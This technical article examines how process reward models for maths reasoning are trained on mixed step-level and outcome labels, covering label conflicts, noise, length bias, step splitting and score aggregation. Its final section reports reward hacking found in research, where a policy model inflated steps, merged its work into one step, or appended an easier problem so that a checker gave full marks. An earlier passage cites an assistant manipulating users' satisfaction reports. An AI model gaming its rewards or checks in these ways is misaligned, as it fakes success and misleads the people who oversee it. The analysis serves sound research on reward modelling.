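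The inference is weaker where the score's absolute level matters. RSP finds errors on ProcessBench by looking for the first step where p is below 0.5, but a Bradley-Terry score has no such threshold because its zero point is arbitrary. Outcome labels may also help RSP in beam search by putting different branches on the same scale. Whole-output pairs wouldn't necessarily do that unless the loss also applied to prefixes.

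There is less evidence from pairwise training. Tree-PLV and rStar-Math both did well with pairwise losses, but rStar-Math's ablation doesn't separate the contributions of the two kinds of pair. The combined-training results for RSP and CRM also come mostly from maths, with reward models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Maths is probably a favourable case for mixing process and outcome labels, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the labels mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues expected the labels to disagree more in other domains, giving the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. In that case, the outcome label would reward a step that a careful annotator would reject.

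## When step labels and outcome labels disagree

Even in maths, step labels and outcome labels sometimes conflict. A Bradley-Terry model gives each text a single score, so it can fit step-level and whole-output pairs together only if one scoring function can rank every pair of both kinds as labelled. In Ford's diagram of winners and losers, this means no path of arrows leads from a text back to itself.

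### When one score can satisfy both

Suppose the preferred candidate in every step-level pair is the one from which a particular language model is more likely to reach the right answer, and every whole-output pair has a right answer preferred to a wrong one. Then the model's probability of success ranks all the pairs correctly, because that probability is 1 for a finished solution with the right answer and 0 for one with a wrong answer.

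The step-level pairs must all be based on completions from the same model, though. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two fine-tuned models, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, complete the same 1,000 solutions from every step. The two models' labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Some of the mismatch is sampling noise, but pooling pairs from several completion models can create contradictions even when each model's pairs are consistent.

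The condition fails if annotators judge steps for correctness while a program scores outputs by their final answers. Solution C in the milk problem wrongly puts the total at 210 gallons in step 2. Suppose the candidates for step 3 are "210 − 24 = 186" and "210 − 24 = 176". The first subtraction is right and the second is wrong, so an annotator prefers the first. But continuing from 186 gives $651, while continuing from 176 gives the right answer, $616, so a final-answer check ranks the wrong subtraction higher.

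A disagreement between step and outcome labels affects training only if both preferences apply to the same texts, or to texts that the network treats alike. Most step-level pairs stop partway through a solution, so a flexible network could in principle satisfy both kinds of label by scoring unfinished text on its correctness and finished text on its answer. Direct contradictions arise when step-level pairs include the last step, or when the loss also applies to prefixes of complete solutions, as in Tree-PLV. Indirect contradictions can arise anywhere, because the network uses the same features for unfinished and finished text.

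### Three hard cases

Solutions E and F below are invented, like Solution C.

| | Solution C: errors cancel | Solution E: error repaired | Solution F: last slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 50 |
| Step 2 | 68 + 82 + 50 = 210 | 68 + 82 = 150 | 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 |
| Step 3 | 210 − 24 = 176 | That omits this morning's milk: 150 + 50 = 200 | 200 − 24 = 176 |
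| Step 4 | 176 × 3.50 = 616 | (200 − 24) × 3.50 = 616 | 176 × 3.50 = 606 |
| Final answer | Right | Right | Wrong |
| First mistake | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 4 |

Output C reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a whole-output pair based on final answers ranks it above F. A step-level pair based on correctness ranks F's second step above C's. If the loss also applies to prefixes, the whole-output pair trains the model to score the prefix ending in 210 above the one ending in 200, the reverse of the step-level ranking.

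If both kinds of pair reflect success probability, this conflict mostly averages out. Suppose a model succeeds seven times in eight from 200 and once in eight from 210. Among sampled pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the prefix ending in 200 wins 49 times for every time it loses, so a pair like C and F is a rare exception. The conflict doesn't average out with correctness labels, because 210 is always rejected.

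When a solution repairs an early error, whether its step and outcome labels disagree depends on the labelling rule. Uesato and colleagues label everything after the first major mistake incorrect, including the last step of Solution E, even though the solution's outcome label is "correct". For solutions that correct themselves, Yang and colleagues propose labelling a step incorrect if it builds on an unresolved mistake, but correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Steps 3 and 4 of Solution E are then correct, so the last step's label matches the outcome label. Step 2 is still incorrect, which is a problem only if someone copies the final label to it.

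Existing process reward models handle solutions with corrected errors badly. Yang and colleagues tested three models on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer, one set without errors and one with errors that were later corrected. Accuracy at recognising the solutions as correct fell from 0.98 on the first set to 0.88 on the second for the best model, from 0.93 to 0.59 for another, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

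**Sound reasoning with a slip at the end.** Solution F is the mildest case. Its first three steps are labeled positive, and step 4 and the outcome are both labeled negative, so the labels agree at step 4, the only point where both apply. They conflict only if the developer applies the outcome label to every step or averages the step scores. Three of F's four steps are correct, compared with one of C's under Uesato and colleagues' rule, so averaging ranks F above C, the reverse of the ranking from a final-answer check.

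Labels from sampled continuations estimate the probability of success, so they can mislead a developer who uses them as labels of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes wrong steps that get high scores because the model repairs them later, and right steps that get low scores because the model makes a mistake later.

### What the loss does with a contradiction

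Suppose a reward model adds *a* points to a solution's score for sound working and *b* points for a right answer. Solution A has both and Solution B has neither, so the gap between them is *a* + *b*. Training on pairs like this increases the sum but provides no information about the difference between *a* and *b*. Only pairs like C and F, where C has just the right answer and F has just the sound working, provide that information, because their gap is *b* − *a*. A small group of hard cases can therefore determine how the model weighs sound working against a right answer.

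Say the training set has 32 such pairs. In 28 of them a program compared final answers and chose the solution like C. In the other four, an annotator compared the working and chose the solution like F. The best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the labels:

gap = ln(28 / 4) = ln 7 ≈ 1.95

The model ranks C well above F. With 16 pairs of each kind the gap would be zero, and with the numbers reversed it would be −1.95. Changing the weight of pairs in the loss has the same effect as changing their number, so doubling the weight of the four annotated pairs would reduce the gap to ln(28/8), or 1.25.

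When step labels and outcome labels disagree, the ratio between them in the training data determines which standard the reward model learns. The model can learn to score correct answers above sound reasoning even if nobody believes they matter more, because answers are easier to check than steps and outcome labels may therefore outnumber step labels.

You can't tell from the score that anyone made a choice, because the gap would also be 1.95 if everyone used the same standard and seven out of eight judges preferred C. Ordinary validation can miss the problem too. On held-out pairs of this type from the same mixture, the model would agree with 87.5% of the labels but be wrong on every pair labelled for its working. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of label would expose this.

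### Random errors and systematic ones

One reply is that a ranking loss can tolerate a lot of label noise. This is true if the errors are random. If a share ε of labels flips regardless of content, an output that should win with probability p wins with probability:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

This probability is above one half whenever p is above one half and ε is below it. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the output wins 74% of the time. The reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the order stays the same, and more data makes that order easier to learn.

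Conflicts between standards aren't random in this sense. Suppose only 5% of a dataset consists of pairs like C and F, and final-answer labels rank the flawed working higher in all of them. The error rate is a quarter of the one above, yet a model trained on these labels will learn the wrong order for such pairs, and more data will make it more confident in that order. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a 2026 paper on learning step scores from outcome labels, calls the underlying problem one-sided label noise, meaning that some solutions with wrong steps are labeled "correct".

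### How sampled, judged and human labels compare

The most detailed evidence on these conflicts comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from three sources. For the sampled labels, the team generated eight continuations from each step and gave the step a hard label of "correct" if at least one reached the correct final answer. For the judged labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the steps of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K.

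The table shows each model's average accuracy when choosing among eight solutions, its ProcessBench score, and how often it found the error in ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Sampled (the team's own) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2% |
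| Judged by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2% |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. The comparison between the team's sampled and judged labels is better controlled because only the labels differ, and judged labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench.

In the last three rows, best-of-8 accuracy falls as error detection improves. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N tests give higher scores to models that tolerate flawed solutions, since a test that checks only the answer gives full credit for choosing Solution C. But the accuracy differences are only about a point, and the Math-Shepherd model did worst on both measures, so the trade-off isn't a general rule. Majority voting scored 66.2, higher than any model in the table.

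#### How often right answers hide wrong steps

The team also had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer. The working contained a mistake in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems. Solutions like C are therefore unusual on easy problems and common on hard ones, so a mixture of labels that works well for school arithmetic could cause a lot of trouble on competition maths.

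ProcessBench has 521 such solutions, and every earlier open process reward model that the team tested averaged below 50% at finding the error in them. Math-Shepherd's own model averaged 13.9%, while the team's final models averaged 53.9% (7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion). These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If every case counts equally, the larger model found about 66% of the errors.

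#### Drift towards judging outcomes

When a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score matters most. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of responses in which that score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer. The share was 54.6% and 52.9% for the two EurusPRM models, 44.5% for Math-Shepherd's model and 42.2% for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, but only about 18% for their own two models. They conclude that optimising for best-of-N has made process reward models more like outcome reward models.

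The measure is limited evidence for this. The EurusPRM models learned from outcome labels through implicit process rewards, so we would expect them to focus on the answer. The lowest figures, 9.1% and 9.8%, came from models that were trained on sampled labels and were poor at finding errors.

A comparison of scoring rules gives better evidence that the labels measure different things. For the model trained on the team's 860,000 sampled labels, scoring solutions by their last step gave a best-of-8 accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 65.9% for the product of the step scores and 64.1% for the minimum. For the model trained on human labels, the minimum was best, at 65.6%, and the last score was worst, at 64.7%. This is the expected pattern, because the success probability at the last step already takes the whole solution into account, while a solution judged by the correctness of its steps is only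 as good as its weakest step.

#### Consensus filtering

The team's remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if the sampled labels and the language-model judge agree on where the first error is. This kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for all the sampled labels and 46.5 for the judge's labels alone. On this dataset, filtering reduced the amount of training data but did not improve accuracy over using only the judge's labels.

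The gains were larger when the team started with 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. The ProcessBench score rose from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels and to 49.3 with soft labels. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the distinction that ProcessBench tests. The team didn't report a model trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million samples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from requiring agreement.

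These results also support the argument about systematic errors. Increasing the sampled data from 860,000 to 3 million raised the ProcessBench score only from 40.1 to 40.2. Discarding half of the larger set raised it by 26 points. If the errors had been random, the extra data should have helped more.

Filtering removes most of the hard cases, so it doesn't settle which standard is right for them. In Solution C, the judge would find the error in step 2, but if even one completion from that step reached 616, sampling would label the step correct and the filter would drop the solution. The model has to generalise to such cases from clearer ones. The final models' results on flawed solutions with right answers suggest it can do this moderately well.

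### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Language models now supply many of the preferences in training sets, usually by writing a critique and then naming a winner. The resulting pair includes only the verdict, so bad reasoning behind a right verdict, as in Solution C, isn't visible in the training data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. They explain that a verdict is easy to guess because it has only two possible values. A maths answer is much harder to guess, and they found very few mismatches between answers and working on 500 MATH problems. This seems inconsistent with the 11.9% that human checkers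 found on MATH, though the solutions came from different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than people checked the 500 problems.

Flawed reasons can matter even when two judges' verdicts are about equally accurate. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on a standard preference benchmark was 74.1% and 74.7%. The reasons didn't match the reference critique in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. In a typical mismatch, the judge credited a response for its bullet points when its real advantage was empathy. When each judge supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model, the reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

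With only two judges, other differences between them could explain the result. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference critiques and determined which reasons matched them, so the exact rates depend on its judgments. But Lai and colleagues also found that training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its rate of bad reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, while raising its accuracy to 75.5%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right cut the rate to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%.

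*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model choosing the right response for a poor reason. A user asked for adverts of no more than 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that human experts preferred. o3 detected that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini credited the preferred response for having a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons that human experts gave.

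Checking that a judge's reasoning supports its verdict won't catch this kind of error. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, annotators read the reasoning behind wrong verdicts and tried to infer the verdict from it. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2%.

### Remedies

**Filtering or correcting the labels** is the best-tested approach, but its value depends on how accurately the filter detects conflicts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a filter that discards the half of correct-answer solutions that a process reward model scores lowest. Claude labelled 26.3% of the original solutions as flawed, and the filter removed 65.9% of those, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18% of the remaining solutions are still flawed.

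Xie and colleagues correct labels instead of discarding solutions. They use a language model to find successful continuations that revise the step being labelled, and they stop counting those continuations in the step's favour. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Several more rounds of training, in which the model's predictions replaced labels that strongly conflicted with them, raised the score to 57.4. Unlike the pseudo-labels in Gan and colleagues' comparison, these replacements came from a model already trained on the corrected labels.

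**Separate heads** remove the contradiction, because F can outrank C on a head for sound working while C outranks F on a head for right answers. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the model first predicts whether a step contains particular types of error, then uses those predictions to estimate the step's reward. A developer who combines the heads into one final score sets an explicit weight for each standard, which is easier to inspect and change than a mixing ratio fixed during training.

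**Marking which standard applies in the input** does much the same with a single head. The developer adds a line to specify whether the comparison concerns the working or the answer. The 28 pairs and the four pairs then have different inputs, so the model can fit both. The added line makes explicit what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context". The developer needs a record of how each pair got its label, and four examples may be too few for the model to learn the rarer standard.

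**Modelling repair** resolves Solution E because the score can fall at step 2 and recover at step 3. It doesn't resolve Solution C, where no later step corrects the mistake. Training data are also scarce, since annotators for PRM800K stopped at the first error and public datasets contain few labelled repairs. To check what their model had learned, Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps. Their model's estimated repair probabilities were generally higher for steps that fixed an error than for steps that left it in place.

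Yang and colleagues get the missing labels from a language-model judge that follows their two rules. On a test of individual steps from solutions in this style, their model had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing model. When choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

**Ranking the standards** is another way to make the pairs compatible. If a right answer always beats a wrong one, and the quality of the working only decides between solutions with the same outcome, the order is A, C, F, with no contradiction. When building training pairs, a developer would use the working to choose between A and C, which final-answer labels can't separate, but never between C and F. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to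 reinforcement learning. It centres process scores separately for right and wrong solutions, so that a fluent wrong solution can't gain from a generally high process score. The paper reports consistent accuracy gains on several maths benchmarks. The method needs a reliable way to sort solutions by outcome.

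## Imbalance, length, format and scale in mixed datasets

A mixed dataset can produce a poor reward model even if every label is correct and no two labels conflict. One kind of pair can dominate training, and the model can learn to score text higher for being long or finished rather than for being good.

### How much each kind of pair contributes

Suppose a search tree supplies four pairs at each step of a solution, and the pairs at the last step compare whole outputs, as in rStar-Math. An eight-step solution then has 28 step-level pairs and 4 whole-output pairs, so the whole-output pairs contribute an eighth of an unweighted loss. For a 20-step solution, they contribute a twentieth. In OpenPRM's training set, about 7% of the pairs were whole-output pairs.

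These shares change during training because pairs that the model already ranks confidently have small gradients. If the whole-output pairs reach a gap of 3 while the step-level pairs are still at 0.4, the whole-output pairs provide less than 2% of the gradient with respect to the gaps. The model already ranks the whole-output pairs correctly, so this may be harmless, but such a small gradient does little to preserve those rankings while the step-level pairs keep changing the network.

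Pairs also differ in how strongly they move the network at the same gap. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the size of a Bradley-Terry update into two factors. For the weights of the scalar head:

size of update = (1 − σ(gap)) × distance between the two hidden states

The hidden states are taken from the last token of each text. If they vary smoothly with the parameters, a similar product gives an upper limit on the gradient for the rest of the network. Among pairs with nearly the same gap, the gradients still grew with the distance. RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which can differ by a single bug in otherwise identical code, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

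Two sibling steps share their whole prefix and often much of their wording, so they are probably close together too, although Xie and colleagues tested only whole responses. If complete solutions were five times as far apart as siblings, the 4 whole-output pairs would initially account for about 42% of the summed update sizes instead of 12.5%. A developer can't tell from pair counts alone which kind of pair dominates, but can find out by logging the product above separately for each kind, since the forward pass already computes both factors.

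The simplest remedy is to average the loss within each kind of pair and then combine the averages:

loss = w × (average over step-level pairs) + (1 − w) × (average over whole-output pairs)

With w = 0.5, each whole-output pair in the example counts seven times as much as a step-level pair. Repeating the whole-output pairs seven times would give the same ratio, but it would mean training on them for seven epochs, and reward models tend to overfit after one. The studies of mixed labels varied the amount of data but not this weight, so a developer has to try several values and check accuracy on each kind of pair.

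Xie and colleagues correct for distance instead. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the average distance in recent batches to the pair's own distance. They tested it with two small backbones and two datasets. RewardBench averages rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and reasoning scores rose by 3.3 to 7.6. Some other scores fell, including one chat score that dropped from 86.0 to 83.8. The method did worse than the ordinary loss without the running average.

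In a mixed dataset, NormBT would probably give more weight to sibling steps, including mislabeled ones. Sampled step labels contain many errors, so it would make sense to filter them first, for example by requiring a minimum difference between success estimates, as Tree-PLV does.

Pairwise training avoids one imbalance that affects pointwise training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes the high scores that process reward models give to plausible but wrong steps partly to their training data. Correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even within wrong solutions, because several sound steps often come before the first decisive error. A pointwise model can therefore lower its loss by raising all its scores slightly. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores in each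 pair.

But pairs have their own selection effect. A step yields a pair only if its candidates include a good one and a bad one, so easy steps that the language model always gets right supply no training data. Counting pairs by step position and problem difficulty will show which parts of the solutions are missing from the data.

### Shared text and leakage

The 32 pairs from that solution aren't independent. They all concern one problem, and the four pairs at each step come from four texts, two chosen and two rejected. If the later pairs follow the same path, their prefixes also repeat the earlier steps. In the milk problem, "68 − 18 = 50" would appear in every pair after step 1. A network that has memorised the problem can rank many of its pairs without learning anything general. Averaging the losses within each problem, as Ouyang and colleagues did, limits this effect.

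Shared text also makes it easy to build a misleading test set. Suppose one step has two chosen candidates, P and Q, and two rejected ones, R and S, which form the pairs P–R, P–S, Q–R and Q–S. If a developer puts a random 10% of all pairs in the test set and P–R is one of them, there is an 81% chance that P–S and Q–R are both in the training set. In that case the model has already been trained on P as chosen and R as rejected, so it can rank P above R from memory.

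The remedy is to split the data by problem before building pairs. Paraphrases of a problem and copies of it in other source datasets should stay on the same side of the split. A developer who suspects leakage can train once with a random split and once with a split by problem. If accuracy is much higher with the random split, memorisation probably accounts for most of the difference.

Public benchmarks need the same care, because many training sets draw on the same maths problems. Before training on PRM800K, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen removed its overlaps with their test set. Xie and colleagues used a version of the Skywork preference data whose developers had removed its overlaps with RewardBench.

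Correlation also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose a test set has 28 step-level pairs from each of 500 problems, and the correlation between errors on the same problem is 0.2. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 6.4 times what it would be for independent pairs (1 + 27 × 0.2), so the 14,000 pairs give about the same precision as 2,200 independent ones. Resampling whole problems instead of single pairs gives a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation.

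### Telling finished text from unfinished text

A finished output contains an answer, is usually longer than a fragment, and may end with an end-of-sequence token. How the developer builds the pairs determines whether a reward model can use these cues to guess the label.

| Pair | Can completeness reveal the winner? |
|---|---|
| Two sibling steps, both before the end | No, because both texts are unfinished |
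| Two finished solutions | No, unless one of them stopped at the length limit without an answer |
| Two solutions cut after the same number of steps | Only if one has already ended |
| A finished solution and a fragment | Yes |

Pairs in the last row are a problem if the finished text usually wins. The network could then fit nearly all of them by learning that finished text beats unfinished text, with little need to assess the mathematics. Solutions cut off at the length limit cause a similar problem among whole-output pairs. An answer check marks them all wrong, so a missing answer reliably indicates a rejected output.

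Before training the reward model, a developer can test for these shortcuts by training a small classifier to pick the chosen member of each pair from only the two lengths, the end tokens and whether an answer is present. The classifier should do no better than chance. If it is right 80% of the time, the reward model could also reach 80% accuracy without judging any reasoning.

Removing the cues from every pair creates a subtler problem. If the pairs compare finished outputs only with finished outputs, and fragments only with fragments, adding 2 points to every finished output's score doesn't change the loss. This bonus is harmless when the system ranks 16 complete solutions. But in a beam search, where some candidates finish before others, it could put a poor finished solution ahead of a promising unfinished one. A 2-point penalty would have the opposite effect and keep the search from stopping.

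If whole outputs end with an end-of-sequence token and fragments with a line break, the scalar head reads its input from two different kinds of token. Adding the same scoring token after both kinds of text removes this difference. The answer itself remains, but it is a legitimate part of the text. To compare finished with unfinished solutions, the developer also needs pairs that match one against the other, with each kind sometimes preferred, or a squared-error target that puts both on one scale, as Chen and colleagues used.

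### Length bias in either direction

Even sibling steps can differ in length. If the longer step is chosen in 70% of pairs, a model that uses only relative length will learn to score the longer step higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for length bias by lengthening steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite the step at greater length. The same process reward model scored the original and longer versions, and it consistently gave the longer ones higher scores. A rewrite may also make a step clearer, but that can't explain the higher scores for duplicated text.

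They tried three remedies:

- subtracting a penalty proportional to the step's length
- training a second network to estimate how much of the score comes from length and wordiness, then removing that part
- training both networks together, with a term that discourages the reward model's scores from correlating with length

All three together raised the accuracy of best-of-16 selection on 500 MATH problems from 44.8% to 49.2% and made the selected solutions 44% shorter when Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the solutions. With solutions from two older maths models, accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points, although the selected solutions were still shorter. The length penalty alone shortened the solutions but did little to improve accuracy.

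These models were trained with cross-entropy loss, so the effect may differ in size under Bradley-Terry training. The test works for any reward model, though, and doesn't need new labels.

Length bias can favour long outputs or penalise them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward model scores for correct maths answers averaging 171 words and correct versions averaging 477. An older reward model favoured the long versions, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised them. *LUCID* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate steps and reports a bias against long ones. The model under-rated steps of up to 200 characters by 7 to 10 percentage points and longer steps by about 30. Length accounts for only part of that difference, because long steps also tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini rated all steps too harshly.

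The *LUCID* result matters for mixed datasets because language models now label many of their steps. The bias was largest, at 44 points, for restatements in the last fifth of a solution, which often summarise the final answer. A judge with this bias would reject many closing steps that an answer check marks as correct.

The bias can favor either longer or shorter text, so a fixed length penalty could make it worse. Balancing the training pairs is safer. The developer groups the pairs by difference in length and, within each group, keeps as many pairs where the longer text is preferred as pairs where the shorter text is. This discards some real information if good steps do tend to be longer, so it's worth running the lengthening test first to check for a length bias.

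### Where one step ends and the next begins

Datasets define steps differently. The Qwen team split solutions at blank lines, while other datasets use single line breaks, sentences or tool calls. If both members of a pair use the same separator, it can't directly distinguish them, but it can indicate which dataset the pair came from. The network may then learn a different standard for each separator and behave unpredictably with unfamiliar ones.

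Step size also changes what a label means. If a language model gets each calculation right 95% of the time, a step with four calculations is correct 81% of the time. Smaller steps also yield more pairs per solution, so the dataset with the smallest steps gets the largest share of an unweighted loss.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *PRPO* that where a model's output is split into segments can determine whether training works at all. They compared three ways of splitting it, using the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model to score the segments during reinforcement learning. The figures are accuracy on MATH for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

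| Where the cuts fall | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random points | 2.4% |
| At equal intervals | 29.8% |
| Where the model was most uncertain about the next token | 64.4% |
| No process rewards | 61.2% |

Points of high uncertainty often coincide with words such as "however" that begin a new line of reasoning. Ding and colleagues suggest that cuts at other points put correct and incorrect work in the same segment, so any single reward for that segment is partly wrong. The reward model may also have scored text that stopped mid-sentence unreliably, because the steps it was trained on ended at blank lines.

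A developer can check for this problem by splitting the same solutions in two sensible ways and seeing whether the model's ranking changes. The remedy is to convert all the data to one separator and roughly one step size before training, then split solutions the same way when the model is used. Merging small steps is easier than dividing large ones, which requires new labels. A merged step is correct only if all its parts are, and its success probability is the one measured after its last part.

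### Why the gaps differ in size

The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, so an easy pair should have a larger gap than a subtle one. The gap is 4.6 if judges choose one solution over another 99 times out of 100, but only 0.4 if they choose one step over another 6 times out of 10.

Most training pairs have only one label, however, and then other things, such as label noise, affect the gap. If 20% of the step labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting gap can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.4, no matter how clear the difference between the steps is. If 1% of the whole-output labels are wrong at random, the limit is about 4.6.

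Distance matters here as well, because the scalar head is linear:

gap = head weights · (hidden state of chosen − hidden state of rejected)

The reward gap is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the hidden states. Two steps that differ by one digit may have similar hidden states, and therefore a small gap, even if one is right and the other is fatally wrong. If the gap is 4 between two solutions and 0.5 between two steps, the solutions don't necessarily differ eight times as much in quality.

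A calibration check on held-out pairs shows whether a given score gap corresponds to the same probability of preference for step-level and whole-output pairs. When the model gives one step a 70–80% probability of being preferred, that step should be the chosen one about 75% of the time, and the same should hold for whole outputs. If either kind is miscalibrated, the developer can divide the gaps by a constant fitted separately for each kind. This makes the probabilities more accurate without changing any ranking within a kind. Step scores still can't be compared with whole-output scores, because the zero point for each kind is arbitrary.

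### Turning step scores into a solution score

Four common rules combine step scores into a score for the whole solution: the last score, the minimum, the product and the mean. Suppose a pointwise model gives the following probabilities of correctness to three solutions of the milk problem. Solution A has no errors, E has an error in step 2 that is later corrected, and F has an error in the final multiplication.

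| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| E, right | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| F, wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.74 |

Only the last score clearly separates E from F. But it depends entirely on how well the model scores the whole solution at the end, and it ignores any error that lowered an earlier score but not the last one. The product penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.95 come to 0.36. The mean can instead favour long solutions, because the other steps dilute an error. Nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.905, slightly more than a short solution with every step at 0.90.

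No rule was best in every experiment. In the Qwen team's comparison, the best rule depended on where the step labels came from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last score with the product in best-of-8 selection for four language models. The averages differed by at most 0.2 points for three of them, and the last score was one point ahead for the fourth. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and that the maximum, which was the best rule in ToolComp, did poorly.

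*Grounding the Score* (2026) favours the geometric mean of step scores for models that reason about images. For T steps, this is the product of the scores, raised to the power 1/T, which removes most of the penalty for length. It was best or nearly best among five rules.

All of these rules are easier to justify for probabilities than for Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose the steps of one two-step solution score 1 and 4, and those of another score 2 and 2.5. Multiplying the step scores gives 4 and 5, so the second solution ranks higher. Adding 10 to every score leaves the training loss unchanged, but the products become 154 and 150 and the order reverses. Applying σ to each score first doesn't help, because subtracting 10 from every score then reverses the order. σ(r) is the probability of beating an imaginary output that scores zero, and the loss doesn't determine how good that output is.

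For a Bradley-Terry model trained on sibling pairs and whole-output pairs, the last score is the safest default for ranking solutions, because whole-output pairs compare the scores at the ends of solutions from different branches. Adding the same constant to every prefix of a problem doesn't change the ranking by last score, minimum or mean. But sibling pairs leave a separate constant undetermined for each prefix, and two solutions have different prefixes once they diverge. The minimum or the mean could then reflect these constants instead of the quality of the steps. These two rules need prefix comparisons across branches, or targets on a common scale.

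Thresholds have the same difficulty. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tests several process reward models on ProcessBench, and three of them give real-valued scores instead of probabilities. To decide which steps count as wrong for those three, the paper uses the threshold that gives the best result on ProcessBench's MATH problems. This slightly inflates the three models' results on those problems, and it assumes that the scores have the same zero point on every problem. A threshold chosen on separate validation problems would be fairer.

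### What happens when a language model optimises a mixed reward

Three recent studies combined step and outcome rewards during reinforcement learning, and they show how a language model can exploit the combined score. None of them mixed step-level and whole-output pairs in a reward model's training set, so the weights they gave the two rewards can't serve as mixing ratios for data.

#### Step inflation

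Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a model to check each step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 1 or 0)

This did worst of the four rewards they compared. The language model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, a fault they call step inflation. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270. If a solution has ten steps and two are wrong, the step share is 0.8. Adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing either error.

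That adds only 0.04 to the reward, but the training algorithm, GRPO, divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the step share, and the division turns that tiny difference into a full-sized training signal.

A different formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, caused the opposite fault. The language model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Using only the verdict also failed until the team enforced a strict output format. Without that format, the model failed at the assigned problem and then appended another that it could solve. The checker gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tests fell almost to zero.

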